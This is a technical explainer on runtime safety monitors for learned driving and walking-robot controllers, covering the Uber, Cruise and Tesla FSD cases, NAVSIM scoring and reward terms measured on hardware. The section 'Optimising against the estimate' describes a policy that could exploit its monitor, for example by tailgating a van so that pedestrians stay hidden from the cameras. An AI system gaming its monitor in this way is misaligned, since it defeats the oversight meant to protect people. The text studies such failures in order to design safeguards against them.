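Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The first sign of a stationary obstacle appears when it is 20 metres ahead, so the car can just stop if it brakes immediately. If the alarm comes half a second later, the car has 12.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.5) ≈ 8.7 metres per second. Braking after the late alarm still removes two thirds of the car's kinetic energy before the impact.

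In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US transport safety agency, found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was allowed to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, so it needed less than 3 seconds to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

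The software then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 17 metres per second. If it had braked at its limit for the full 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 8 metres per second, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limit allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

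### A fallback that works from the current state

The Uber car's main fallback was its human operator, who was looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact and looked up only about a second before it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) notes that handing control to a human is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

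An alternative is the simplex architecture, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes. A decision block switches from a neural controller to one that performs less well but that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. The switch has to happen while the second controller can still succeed. For braking behind a stationary obstacle at distance d, the condition is

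d > v·τ + v²/(2b)

Engineers can check this rule for every speed the car can reach, which they can't do for a large neural network. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If it assumes the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the road is icy, the car will pass the point where it could still have stopped.

The same requirement applies to the walking robot. Sitting down is a good fallback on a level floor with both feet on the ground, but halfway up a staircase it could cause the fall it is meant to prevent. The robot may need a different fallback there, such as completing the step and holding the rail.

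Ferreira and colleagues give an easier example, a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to anything its laser detects. A car that stopped for every detected object would hardly move, so its fallback has to identify which objects matter, which usually requires another learned detector. They conclude that simple fallbacks for such systems are hard to design and have received too little attention. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that a monitor makes sense only if engineers can define an operating region that is safe, still useful, and easier to verify than the learned system. The paper also recommends an "eyes closed" strategy for when all sensors fail, which for a car might mean slowing down along the last planned path.

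Milder fallbacks make false alarms less disruptive. If a weak warning makes the car slow from 15 to 10 metres per second, its braking distance drops from 18.75 to 8.3 metres, and a later, more certain alarm has a better chance of coming in time. A company could therefore use a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping.

Engineers have to judge the threshold and the fallback together. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes three measures: the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the performance lost to its interventions. In the aircraft-landing tests in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of the images that caused errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. The monitors accepted the other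 half, so even a safe fallback would not have been triggered for those images.

### Errors that the monitor and the policy share

Suppose a driving policy misses one hazard in 1,000, and its monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one hazard in 100,000. But if the monitor misses half of the hazards that the policy misses, both miss one in 2,000, fifty times as many. The monitor's overall accuracy could be the same in both cases.

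Shared sensors make this more likely. Vardal and colleagues' monitor, for example, takes the same inputs as the sign classifier it checks. A monitor that reads the policy's internal features, like Zhang and Cho's classifier, depends even more on the policy.

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) illustrates the concern. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the road-safety agency reviewed, this software failed to detect conditions such as glare and dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't explain how the software detects poor visibility, but if it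 depends on the same cameras, the glare that hides a vehicle can also impair this detection.

Tesla's analysis suggests that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), and NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, because those delays determine whether a driver has time to respond.

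Separate sensors are the most direct remedy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of comparing a lidar distance measurement with one from a stereo camera. Ferreira and colleagues describe similar checks with lidar or a second camera, but point out that these checks work mainly for geometric questions. A lidar can show that an object is 20 metres away, but is much less help in reading a speed-limit sign. Heavy fog can also affect lidar and cameras at the same time.

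A monitor can be partly independent of the network it checks even if both use the same camera. One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that the two should not share failure modes. They tested simple brightness and blur rules as monitors for a network that inspects welds. The rules use the same images as the network but none of its learned features. They caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, but 21% to 32% of the alarms were false. The share of false alarms would be higher in a factory where degraded images were rarer than in the test.

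Engineers should measure how often the monitor catches the policy's actual errors, and do so again whenever they retrain the policy. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) found in simulated driving that improving the controller could make its monitor less effective. In some cases the controller became safer on its own while the whole vehicle became less safe. Suppose the old controller gets into 100 dangerous situations and the monitor catches 90, which leaves 10 crashes. The retrained controller gets into only 40, but they are unusual, and the same monitor with the same threshold catches 20, which leaves 20 crashes.

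### Optimising against the estimate

The controller in that example was not trained to avoid alarms. If engineers do train a policy to raise the monitor's estimate, the estimate can become much less reliable. Suppose the estimate drops when the car passes too close to a pedestrian its cameras have detected. The policy can avoid that drop, and earn the same reward, either by leaving pedestrians more room or by following a van so closely that the van hides them from the cameras.

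Selecting policies by their estimated scores has a similar effect, even without any training on the estimate. Suppose a company has 100 versions of a policy whose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same size. The version with the highest estimate will have an estimated score about 3.5 above average, but a true score only about 1.8 above average. The company still gets a better policy than it would by choosing at random, but a monitor that uses the same estimate will score it about 1.8 too high from the start, because selection favours versions with favourable errors. A planner that generates 100 possible routes and drives the one with the best estimate creates the same bias at run time.

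When the errors are less well-behaved, optimisation can make the true score worse. Something similar happened to Hansen and colleagues' maze agent, whose return collapsed even though each update was a step towards a lower self-supervised loss.

One remedy is to keep a second estimate only for monitoring, trained on different data and preferably using different sensors. In the example with 100 versions, an independent second estimate of the chosen policy would average 1.8 instead of 3.5, which would reveal the exaggeration. This works only if engineers don't use the second estimate to tune or choose policies. If they reject versions until one raises few alarms, they select for the second estimate's errors too.

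Random audits by human reviewers also help. If the gap between their labels and the estimates widens as training continues, the policy is probably exploiting the estimate. A braking rule that uses a separately measured distance adds protection, because hiding a pedestrian from the cameras does not change the distance the lidar measures to the van ahead.

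## Worked example: a driving policy's score

NAVSIM is a public benchmark that scores driving policies on recordings of real traffic. Engineers also use its score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), to train policies, so it can serve as a complete example of a training objective. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes the calculation:

1. The policy receives the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, along with the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It may also use the previous 1.5 seconds.
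2. It outputs a path for the next four seconds, which it can't change afterwards.
3. A simulator drives the car along this path in steps of a tenth of a second. Every other road user moves exactly as in the recording, whatever the simulated car does.
4. Software calculates five terms, each between 0 and 1, and combines them:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

The terms are:

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car's outline overlaps a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The software ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
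- **DAC (drivable area compliance)** is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- **TTC (time to collision)** is 0 if, at any step, the car would hit something within one second by keeping its speed and direction.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by the distance that a reference planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover. It cannot exceed 1.
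- **C (comfort)** is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes, jerks or turns too sharply. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, list the exact limits, which include 4.05 metres per second squared for braking.

### What each term needs on the road

Sorting these terms by their inputs gives the following results:

| Term | Inputs | Source at design time | Source on the road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
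| NC | The path, and every road user's position for four seconds | Annotated recording | Detections and forecasts | Only with outside help |
| TTC | The same, plus speeds | Annotated recording | Detections and forecasts | Only with outside help |
| DAC | The path, the car's exact position and a map | Recorded position and map | Positioning system and stored map | Before the action, with a small error |
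| EP | The path, the route and the reference planner's progress | PDM-Closed, given exact positions | PDM-Closed, given detections | Only with outside help |
| C | The car's own planned motion | Simulated motion | The same calculation | Before the action |

NC and TTC need outside help from an annotator, who labels the recording after the drive. Before acting, the car can only estimate these terms from forecasts. Four seconds later it can check the forecasts against its own detections, as Farid and colleagues' monitor does, but a pedestrian it never detected will be missing from both the forecasts and the detections. If no sensor recorded the pedestrian, the annotator can't label them, and NC can never be computed correctly.

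PDM-Closed's scores give some idea of how much the unknown future matters. The planner originally used this same scoring function to choose its path in a simulator, which gave it the exact current position of everything but not what would happen next. On NAVSIM's test scenes, it averaged 99.8% on DAC, but only 94.6% on NC and 86.9% on TTC. Some of this shortfall may have another cause, because *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) warns that NAVSIM's version of the planner may brake inconsistently.

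The drivable-area term needs no forecast of other people's behaviour, so its main error on the road comes from the car's estimated position and the map. If the planned path leaves a corner of the car 0.2 metres inside the boundary, and the position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, there is about a 2% chance that the corner is actually outside. An outdated map could cause a much larger error, for example at new roadworks.

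Detection errors can also make progress look better than it is. Suppose the reference planner could safely cover 20 metres and the policy plans to cover 16, so EP is 0.8. If the detector reports a parked car that isn't there, the reference planner may cover only 10 metres. The ratio is then 1.6, which the software caps at 1, so the false detection raises the policy's score.

Comfort is the only term the car can compute exactly before it acts, and it is nearly useless for identifying bad driving. One of the agents in *NAVSIM* ignores its cameras and keeps its current speed and direction. It has a perfect comfort score, but averages 68.0% on NC and 57.8% on DAC, and its total is 20.6 out of 100. The learned policies in the same comparison all have comfort scores of at least 99.8%.

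### Collision risk needs its own threshold

Suppose a car makes 80% of the reference planner's progress and every other term is 1. Its score is

(5 + 5 × 0.8 + 2) / 12 = 0.917

If the car comes within a second of a collision, the TTC term becomes 0 and the total score falls to 0.5. If it hits a pedestrian, the total is 0. An alarm triggered by a low total score would therefore work well if the car could compute the terms exactly in advance.

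On the road, the car has to average over what it doesn't know. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an undetected pedestrian is on its path. The expected score is

0.98 × 0.917 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.898

The danger lowers the score by only 0.018, as much as a drop in progress from 0.80 to 0.756 would. An alarm threshold of 0.9 would catch the danger, but would also stop a safe car whose progress fell below 0.76, perhaps because it was following a bus. A threshold of 0.8 would avoid that false alarm but miss the pedestrian. A 2% risk is very high for a car. If a car took this risk in each of the 900 four-second periods in an hour, it would cause about 18 collisions an hour.

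A monitor should therefore estimate the probability of a collision separately and give it a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%, so that good progress and comfort can't offset it. The car still has to estimate realistically how likely it is that there is a pedestrian it hasn't detected. It might base that estimate on a van hiding part of the pavement.

The total is also a poor guide to whether the car should brake. Emergency braking at 6 metres per second squared breaks the comfort limit, so C is 0. Suppose that braking for a pedestrian who turns out not to be there also cuts progress to 0.2. The score is then (5 + 1 + 0)/12 = 0.5. If the pedestrian is there, the reference planner has to stop too, so braking earns full progress and a score of 0.833. Driving on earns 0.917 if the road is clear and 0 if it isn't. With p as the probability of a pedestrian, the two choices have the same expected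 score when

0.917 × (1 − p) = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.833 × p

This gives p = 1/3. A safeguard that maximised the expected PDMS would keep driving unless the estimated chance of hitting somebody was more than one in three. The threshold is this high because even the worst collision loses at most the points for one four-second scene. That may be acceptable for ranking policies on thousands of recorded scenes, but not for driving a real car.

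Engineers would also need new calibration data. NAVSIM leaves out scenes where keeping the same speed and direction scores above 0.8 and scenes where the human driver scored below 0.8. This filtering raises the human drivers' average from 91% to 95% and lowers the average of the agent that doesn't use its cameras from 79% to 22%. Thresholds set on the filtered scenes would not give the same false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic, where much of the driving is waiting or going straight.

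### What NAVSIM v2 adds

The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, give it as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Two of the new terms multiply the whole score, and the other three add to the weighted average. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) and Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, describe what most of them measure:

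| Term | What lowers it | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction (DDC) | Driving the wrong way | Before the action, with a small error |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | Crossing on red during the next four seconds | Only with outside help |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Staying too far from the lane's centre for too long | Before the action, with a small error |
| History comfort (HC) | A planned motion that doesn't fit smoothly with the car's recent motion | Before the action |
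| Extended comfort (EC) | Large differences in acceleration or jerk between successive plans | Before the action |

The car can estimate the traffic-light term from its cameras, but it may not be able to predict whether a green light will turn red in three seconds.

Extended comfort is easier to compute on the road than during some kinds of training. The car only has to store its last plan and compare it with the new one. *Hydra-MDP++* trains a network on scores that a simulator calculates in advance for a fixed set of paths. It leaves out extended comfort, probably because that score depends on which path the policy chose a moment earlier and so isn't fixed for a single path.

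Unlike the original comfort term, extended comfort varies widely between policies, but it is still a poor substitute for the rest of the score because a policy can be very consistent about a bad plan. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the older TransFuser policy has an extended comfort of 87.2 and a total of 76.7, while the newer DriveVLA-W0 has an extended comfort of only 58.9 but a total of 86.1 under the same version of the scoring software.

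EPDMS also uses the human driver's actions. If the human broke a rule in a recorded scene, the software filters the score by giving the policy full marks for that rule. For example, if a lorry blocks the lane and the human drove around it, the policy doesn't lose points for leaving the centre of the lane. A driverless car has no human driver, so it can never compute this filtered score. A monitor without the filter would deduct 2/16, or 0.125, for passing the lorry.

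The filter affects the scores considerably. Gu and colleagues list scores for three policies under both the original scoring software and a version that corrects the filter. The same policies scored 3.4 to 3.8 points higher with the correction.

The benchmark can also test what happens after the first four seconds. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes a second stage with synthetic scenes that start from nearby positions. The software gives more weight to scenes that start close to where the policy's first path ended, then multiplies the weighted average of their scores by the first-stage score. If the first stage scores 0.9, and two follow-up scenes with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 score 1.0 and 0.5, the final score is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The follow-up scenes exist only at design time, so on the road the car can test its response to a new position only by driving there.

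### Training a network to predict the terms

Although the car can't compute the whole score, engineers can train a network to estimate it. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge:

1. They took 700,000 four-second paths from recorded drives and grouped them into 8,192 typical ones.
2. For every training scene, a simulator calculated the terms for each of these paths, using the exact annotations. With about 103,000 scenes, that is over 800 million scored paths.
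3. A network learned to predict the terms from camera images and lidar, with a separate output for each term.
4. At run time, the network predicts the terms for all 8,192 paths, and the software chooses the path with the lowest overall cost.

The second step requires annotations and the recorded future, but the fourth requires only the car's sensors.

With the same set of paths, the policy scored higher when the network predicted each term separately (83.0) than when it predicted only the total (80.2). Adjusting the weights of the predictions and training on the exact value of EP raised the score to 86.5, and combining three larger networks raised it to 91.0. Guo and colleagues reached 91.7 with a single output trained on the total, but they also trained their network to predict which road user each path would hit first, so it still had to learn about collisions specifically. A monitor needs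 separate outputs in any case, because the total alone doesn't show how much of a low score comes from collision risk.

The cost that Hydra-MDP uses to choose a path is not suitable for an alarm. It is

cost = −[w₁·ln Sᵢₘ + w₂·ln S_NC + w₃·ln S_DAC + w₄·ln(5·S_TTC + 5·S_EP + 2·S_C)]

where each S is a predicted term and Sᵢₘ measures similarity to human driving. Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations, partly to compensate for the fact that the network predicts some terms better than others. The best values of w₂ were between 0.1 and 1, and those of w₄ between 1 and 10.

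Suppose w₂ is 0.5 and w₄ is 5. One path has a predicted NC of 0.99 and a weighted sum of 11 out of 12, while another has a predicted NC of 0.90 and a weighted sum of 12. If their other predictions are equal, with a DAC of 1, the first path scores higher under the PDMS formula, at 0.908 against 0.900. But the second path ranks higher under the cost, even though its predicted collision risk is ten times as high. This may be reasonable if the network greatly overestimates collision risk. A monitor, however, would have to use the predicted NC directly, after engineers had calibrated it.

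The software also picks a path only by finding the lowest cost, so it picks one even if all 8,192 paths are dangerous. An alarm has to depend on whether the chosen path is safe enough, not just whether it is better than the others.

### How far predicted scores fall short

Recent policies generate their own candidate paths, and many of these are bad. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) reports that 8.4% of one planner's candidates and 16.6% of another's fail the collision term. A learned scorer has to reject the bad paths, and researchers can measure how well it does so by comparing the path it picks with the candidate that has the highest true score.

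*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) makes this comparison. With its best planner, the learned scorer's choices averaged 94.93 out of 100, while the best available candidates averaged 99.61. The 4.68-point gap comes from having to predict the score. The paper also reports a "zero" rate of 2.27, apparently the percentage of scenes in which the chosen path scored 0. If so, these scenes account for nearly half the gap, even though a nearly perfect path was usually available.

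The loss from imperfect selection grew from 3.70 to 5.03 points between two versions of the planner, even though the later version generated better candidates. The average score of the best candidates rose from 96.94 to 99.77, but the score of the chosen paths rose only from 93.24 to 94.75.

A high score for the chosen paths is also weak evidence that the scorer recognises hazards. When the researchers removed the video from one scorer's input and left the candidate paths unchanged, the score fell by only 3.2 to 4.4 points. Most of the candidates were probably already good, since the part of the system that refined them still had the video. Rare bad candidates have little effect on an average score, but a monitor would need the scorer to recognise them.

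The same paper tested two scorers on two sets of candidates, one from the planner's first stage and one from its second. Each scorer beat the other on candidates from its own stage, by 0.56 points on the first set and 1.19 on the second. The effect is small but is another reason to retest a monitor whenever the policy changes.

Some studies instead judge the chosen path by its distance from the human driver's. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a learned scorer chose the closest of 133 candidates about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random choice. A path slightly further from the human's can be just as safe, so the low rate does not necessarily mean that this scorer chose worse paths than scorers evaluated with PDMS.

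Even the difference from the true score doesn't directly measure how good an alarm would be. A scorer that overrates every path by 0.1 still ranks them perfectly, so it always chooses the best one, but an alarm based on its predictions would come too late or not at all.

Totals close to the human score can hide a difference in risk. Gu and colleagues' planner scores 93.2, and human drivers score 94.8. The humans lose almost all their points for slow progress, with an average EP of 87.5%. The planner makes more progress, at 90.7%, but averages 98.8% on NC and 98.4% on DAC, where the humans have 100%. (The humans' perfect averages are partly due to the filtering, since a scene in which the human scored 0 on either term would not be in the test.)

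One of the planner's failures resembles the example of the pedestrian behind the parked van. A school bus hides much of the road and any crossing traffic, and the human driver moves less than a metre. The planner generates 64 paths, predicts their scores and chooses one that moves the car forward about 10 metres or more. Gu and colleagues attribute such failures to sensor data that doesn't show enough to determine how long the car should wait. The true scores, which they used only in training, could have penalised such a path if the recording later showed somebody crossing.

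The true score has limits too, because the simulated road users never react. Gu and colleagues also tested their planner in HUGSIM, a simulator in which the planner's actions affect what happens next. The planner did better than the others in the comparison, but it completed 51.6% of the routes on average and had a driving score of 39.4 out of 100. HUGSIM uses a different scoring formula and includes deliberately extreme scenes, so these figures don't measure the effect of reactions alone.

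Guo and colleagues took 20 saved versions of their policy and compared each version's score terms on a replayed recording with its results in a reactive simulator. Versions with better NC and TTC scores tended to do worse in the reactive simulator, perhaps because other road users respond to the car there but not in the replay. Comfort was also negatively correlated with the reactive results, probably because the reactive test often required hard braking. The total score was positively correlated with them. Because the comparison covers only 20 versions of the same policy, it is weak evidence against the collision terms in general, but it is a good reason to check any threshold in traffic that reacts.

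### Checking a plan with measured distances

A simpler check doesn't try to reproduce the training score. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance to a car in front:

d = v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake at up to B. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time τ, and then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

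Suppose the speeds are 15 and 10 metres per second, τ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is

7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 − 6.25 = 22.8 metres

At a distance of 10 metres, the car breaks the Mobileye rule but can still pass NAVSIM's TTC term. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so at constant speed the cars would collide in two seconds, and the term requires only one. The Mobileye rule is stricter because it accounts for the possibility that the car in front brakes suddenly.

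The car can apply this rule before it acts, because every input is either a fixed assumption or a quantity it can measure now. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, published in 2019, similarly checks whether road users could still brake without colliding. Neither method requires a recorded future or a reference planner, but both depend on detecting the other road user. Like the simpler rule for a stationary obstacle, they also depend on correct assumptions about braking.

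### The Cruise collision

NAVSIM's collision term is harder to compute on a real car than in a simulator, even after a collision has happened. A simulator stores the outline of every road user, so it can check directly whether two outlines overlap and where. A real car has to infer this from its sensors.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second.

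Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA the following month. The software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the collision for Cruise, found that one of the side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software did not classify or track them as part of a person.

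Even an exact collision term would not have been enough to choose the right response. NC is 0 whether a car has scraped another vehicle or has a person underneath it, but pulling over may be sensible in the first case and is extremely dangerous in the second. The right choice depended on where the pedestrian was, which the score doesn't include. In the recall, Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after a collision like this one.

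## Worked example: a robot controller's reward

The driving score was hard to compute because it depends on other road users and what they do next. A walking reward depends mostly on the robot's own body, which carries sensors, so it seems a better candidate for a run-time safeguard.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 robots at once, which cut the training time to under 20 minutes. The policy receives a commanded speed and direction, and sends target positions to the joints 50 times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The table gives the weights per second and sorts the terms for a real robot with joint encoders, torque measurement, a gyroscope and an accelerometer:

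| Term | Formula | Weight | Source on the real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed along the ground | exp(−e²/0.25) | 1 | Estimate from leg motion and accelerometer | During the episode, if the feet grip |
| Turning speed | exp(−w²/0.25) | 0.5 | Gyroscope | During the episode |
| Vertical speed | −(speed)² | 4 | Estimate from leg motion and accelerometer | During the episode, if the feet grip |
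| Rolling and pitching | −(rotation rate)² | 0.05 | Gyroscope | During the episode |
| Joint motion | −(acceleration)² − (speed)² | 0.001 | Joint encoders | During the episode |
| Joint torques | −(torque)² | 0.00002 | Torque sensors or motor current | During the episode |
| Changes in joint targets | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 | The policy's own commands | Before the action |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Usually nothing | Only with outside help |
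| Long steps | Sum over feet of (time in the air − 0.5 s) | 2 | Foot sensors, or inference from joint motion | During the episode, with errors |

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity along the ground, in metres per second, and w is the same difference for turning rate, in radians per second. A collision is any contact involving a knee or shank, or between a foot and a vertical surface.

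None of the nine reward terms uses ground friction or terrain height directly. The policy receives 108 terrain heights as inputs, which the real robot takes from a map it builds with lidar. Rudin and colleagues found this map "far from perfect" and limited the real robot to 0.6 metres per second because of it. Some other walking rewards do use the terrain. Isaac Lab is a framework for training robots in simulation, and its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* includes a penalty based on the body's height above the ground, which a real robot could only estimate.

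Engineers should take the weights from the training code, because published tables can differ from it. In the code that Rudin's team released, the default weight for each collision is 1, which is 1,000 times the weight in the paper. The default weight for squared joint acceleration is 0.00000025, which is 4,000 times smaller than in the paper.

The acceleration weight makes a large difference to the reward calculated on hardware. In training, the team added errors of up to 1.5 radians per second to the joint speeds that the policy received, based on measurements from the real robot. If a monitor calculated accelerations from successive speeds with independent errors of that size, the typical error would be about 61 radians per second squared for each joint. Over twelve joints, the squared errors would deduct about 45 points per second under the paper's weight and about 0.01 under the code's.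 Perfect tracking of speed and turning earns only 1.5 points per second.

### The velocity term

The first term, exp(−e²/0.25), has the most influence on whether the robot goes where it should. The constant 0.25 is common in walking rewards. Isaac Lab writes the term as exp(−e²/std²), and Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, which reproduces settings for a humanoid robot, has a std of 0.5, so std² is also 0.25.

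A robot that tracks its command perfectly earns exp(0) = 1. If its velocity estimate is off by 0.3 metres per second, the monitor computes

exp(−0.3²/0.25) = exp(−0.36) = 0.70

The same error can also hide a problem. A robot that is 0.3 metres per second too slow should score 0.70, but it scores 1 if the estimate is too high by the same amount.

The estimate is necessary because, as *MARG* (2025) points out, joint encoders and inertial sensors don't measure linear velocity or foot contact directly. A standard estimator works like this:

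1. It identifies the feet that are on the ground.
2. From the joint angles, joint speeds and gyroscope, it calculates how fast each of those feet moves relative to the body.
3. It assumes that the feet are stationary on the ground, so the body must be moving at the same speed in the opposite direction.
4. It combines this result with the accelerometer readings, usually in a Kalman filter.

The third step fails when a foot slips. With leg motion alone, the estimate is

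estimated velocity = true velocity − velocity of the foot over the ground

If a foot slides backwards, its velocity is negative and the estimate is too high. The table shows what happens to a robot with a command of 0.6 metres per second whose legs make the normal walking motion on three surfaces:

| Surface | True speed | Foot's speed over the ground | Estimated speed | True score | Monitor's score |
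|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Wet floor | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Ice | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 |

On ice the robot makes no progress, yet the monitor gives it a perfect score. Averaging over time doesn't remove the error, because the error has the same sign for as long as the feet slide backwards.

Real estimators do better than this because they also use the accelerometer, and many detect slips. *MUSE* (2025) describes an estimator that compares each foot's measured position and velocity with the intended ones. If both differences are too large, it gives the leg measurements less influence. But if every foot slips, an estimator has to rely mainly on the accelerometer, whose errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared produces a velocity error of 0.3 metres per second after three seconds.

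Two groups tested estimators on real four-legged robots, and both made a slippery surface by spreading boric acid powder on a smooth board. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GAIT*, used a Unitree Go1, and Kong, Kim and Hwangbo (2026), in *TRACE*, used a robot called Raibo2. These are the typical velocity errors in metres per second:

| Robot and estimator | Normal floor | Slippery floor | During slips on the slippery floor |
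|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, standard filter | 0.128 | 0.236 | 0.286 |
| Go1, learned estimator | 0.098 | 0.187 | 0.217 |
| Raibo2, filter with slip rejection | 0.069 | 0.079 | Not reported |
| Raibo2, learned estimator | 0.056 | 0.067 | Not reported |

If the whole error is horizontal, an error of 0.128 lowers a perfect robot's score to 0.94, and an error of 0.286 lowers it to 0.72. On Raibo2, the slippery floor hardly mattered, since even the filter's error of 0.079 gives a score of 0.98. Slip rejection can't fully explain the difference between the robots' results, because adding it to the Go1's filter reduced the average error on the slippery floor by only about a tenth. The robots, gaits and surfaces also differed, so engineers have to measure the error on their own robot.

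Changing the policy also means measuring the estimator's error again. Seo and colleagues trained their learned estimator only on a trotting gait. Its error was 0.105 metres per second when the real robot trotted and 0.318 when it bounded. The larger error would lower a perfect score to 0.67, so a monitor could raise an alarm about a new gait that is working well.

Both learned estimators need less than a millisecond per step, so computing power is not the obstacle. Seo and colleagues trained theirs in about 1.2 hours on a consumer graphics card, while Kong and colleagues needed about 20 hours of training in simulation and 15 minutes of real recordings.

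Slipping corrupts the velocity score, so the slip itself may be a better warning. *TACOS* (2026) bases an instability score on how much the measured leg motion disagrees with the assumption that the foot is stationary. A monitor could slow the robot when that disagreement is high, even if the estimated tracking score is perfect.

### Foot contacts

The reward for long steps depends on when each foot leaves the ground and lands again. A robot without foot sensors can infer this from joint and inertial data alone. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) does so with a classifier reported to be about 97% accurate.

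Even that accuracy may be too low for this term. If the software scores each swing when the foot lands, a 0.6-second swing gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 before weighting. One wrong "contact" label in the middle splits it into two swings of about 0.3 seconds, which get −0.2 each, for a total of −0.4. At 50 labels a second, a 0.6-second swing has 30 labels, so if 3% of labels were wrong at random, about 60% of swings would contain at least one error. In practice the errors probably cluster around lift-off and landing, where they affect the score less, and software can ignore very short contacts. But this filtering changes the formula, so engineers would have to calibrate the threshold on the filtered score.

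Shin and knee collisions are harder to detect because a robot usually has no sensor there. A hard knock may show up as an unexpected joint torque, but a light scrape may not.

### Rewards for handling objects

A robot arm's reward usually depends on objects outside its body, and NVIDIA's *Leveraging Privileged Information* lists their exact positions and orientations as privileged information. A plausible reward for moving a cube to a goal is

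rₜ = [1 − tanh(d/0.1)] + 10·success − 0.001·(joint speeds)²

where d is the cube's distance from the goal in metres, and success is 1 if d is below 0.02. (Isaac Lab has a function with the same tanh form for tracking a target position.) The arm can measure its joint speeds, but it has to estimate d from camera images.

Suppose the cube is exactly at the goal and the estimate of its position is off by 3 centimetres. The distance term falls from 1 to 1 − tanh(0.3) = 0.71, which may be acceptable, but the success term falls from 10 to 0. The gripper also hides part of the cube from the camera as it closes, so the estimate is likely to be worst during the grasp, as a walking robot's velocity estimate can be worst during a slip.

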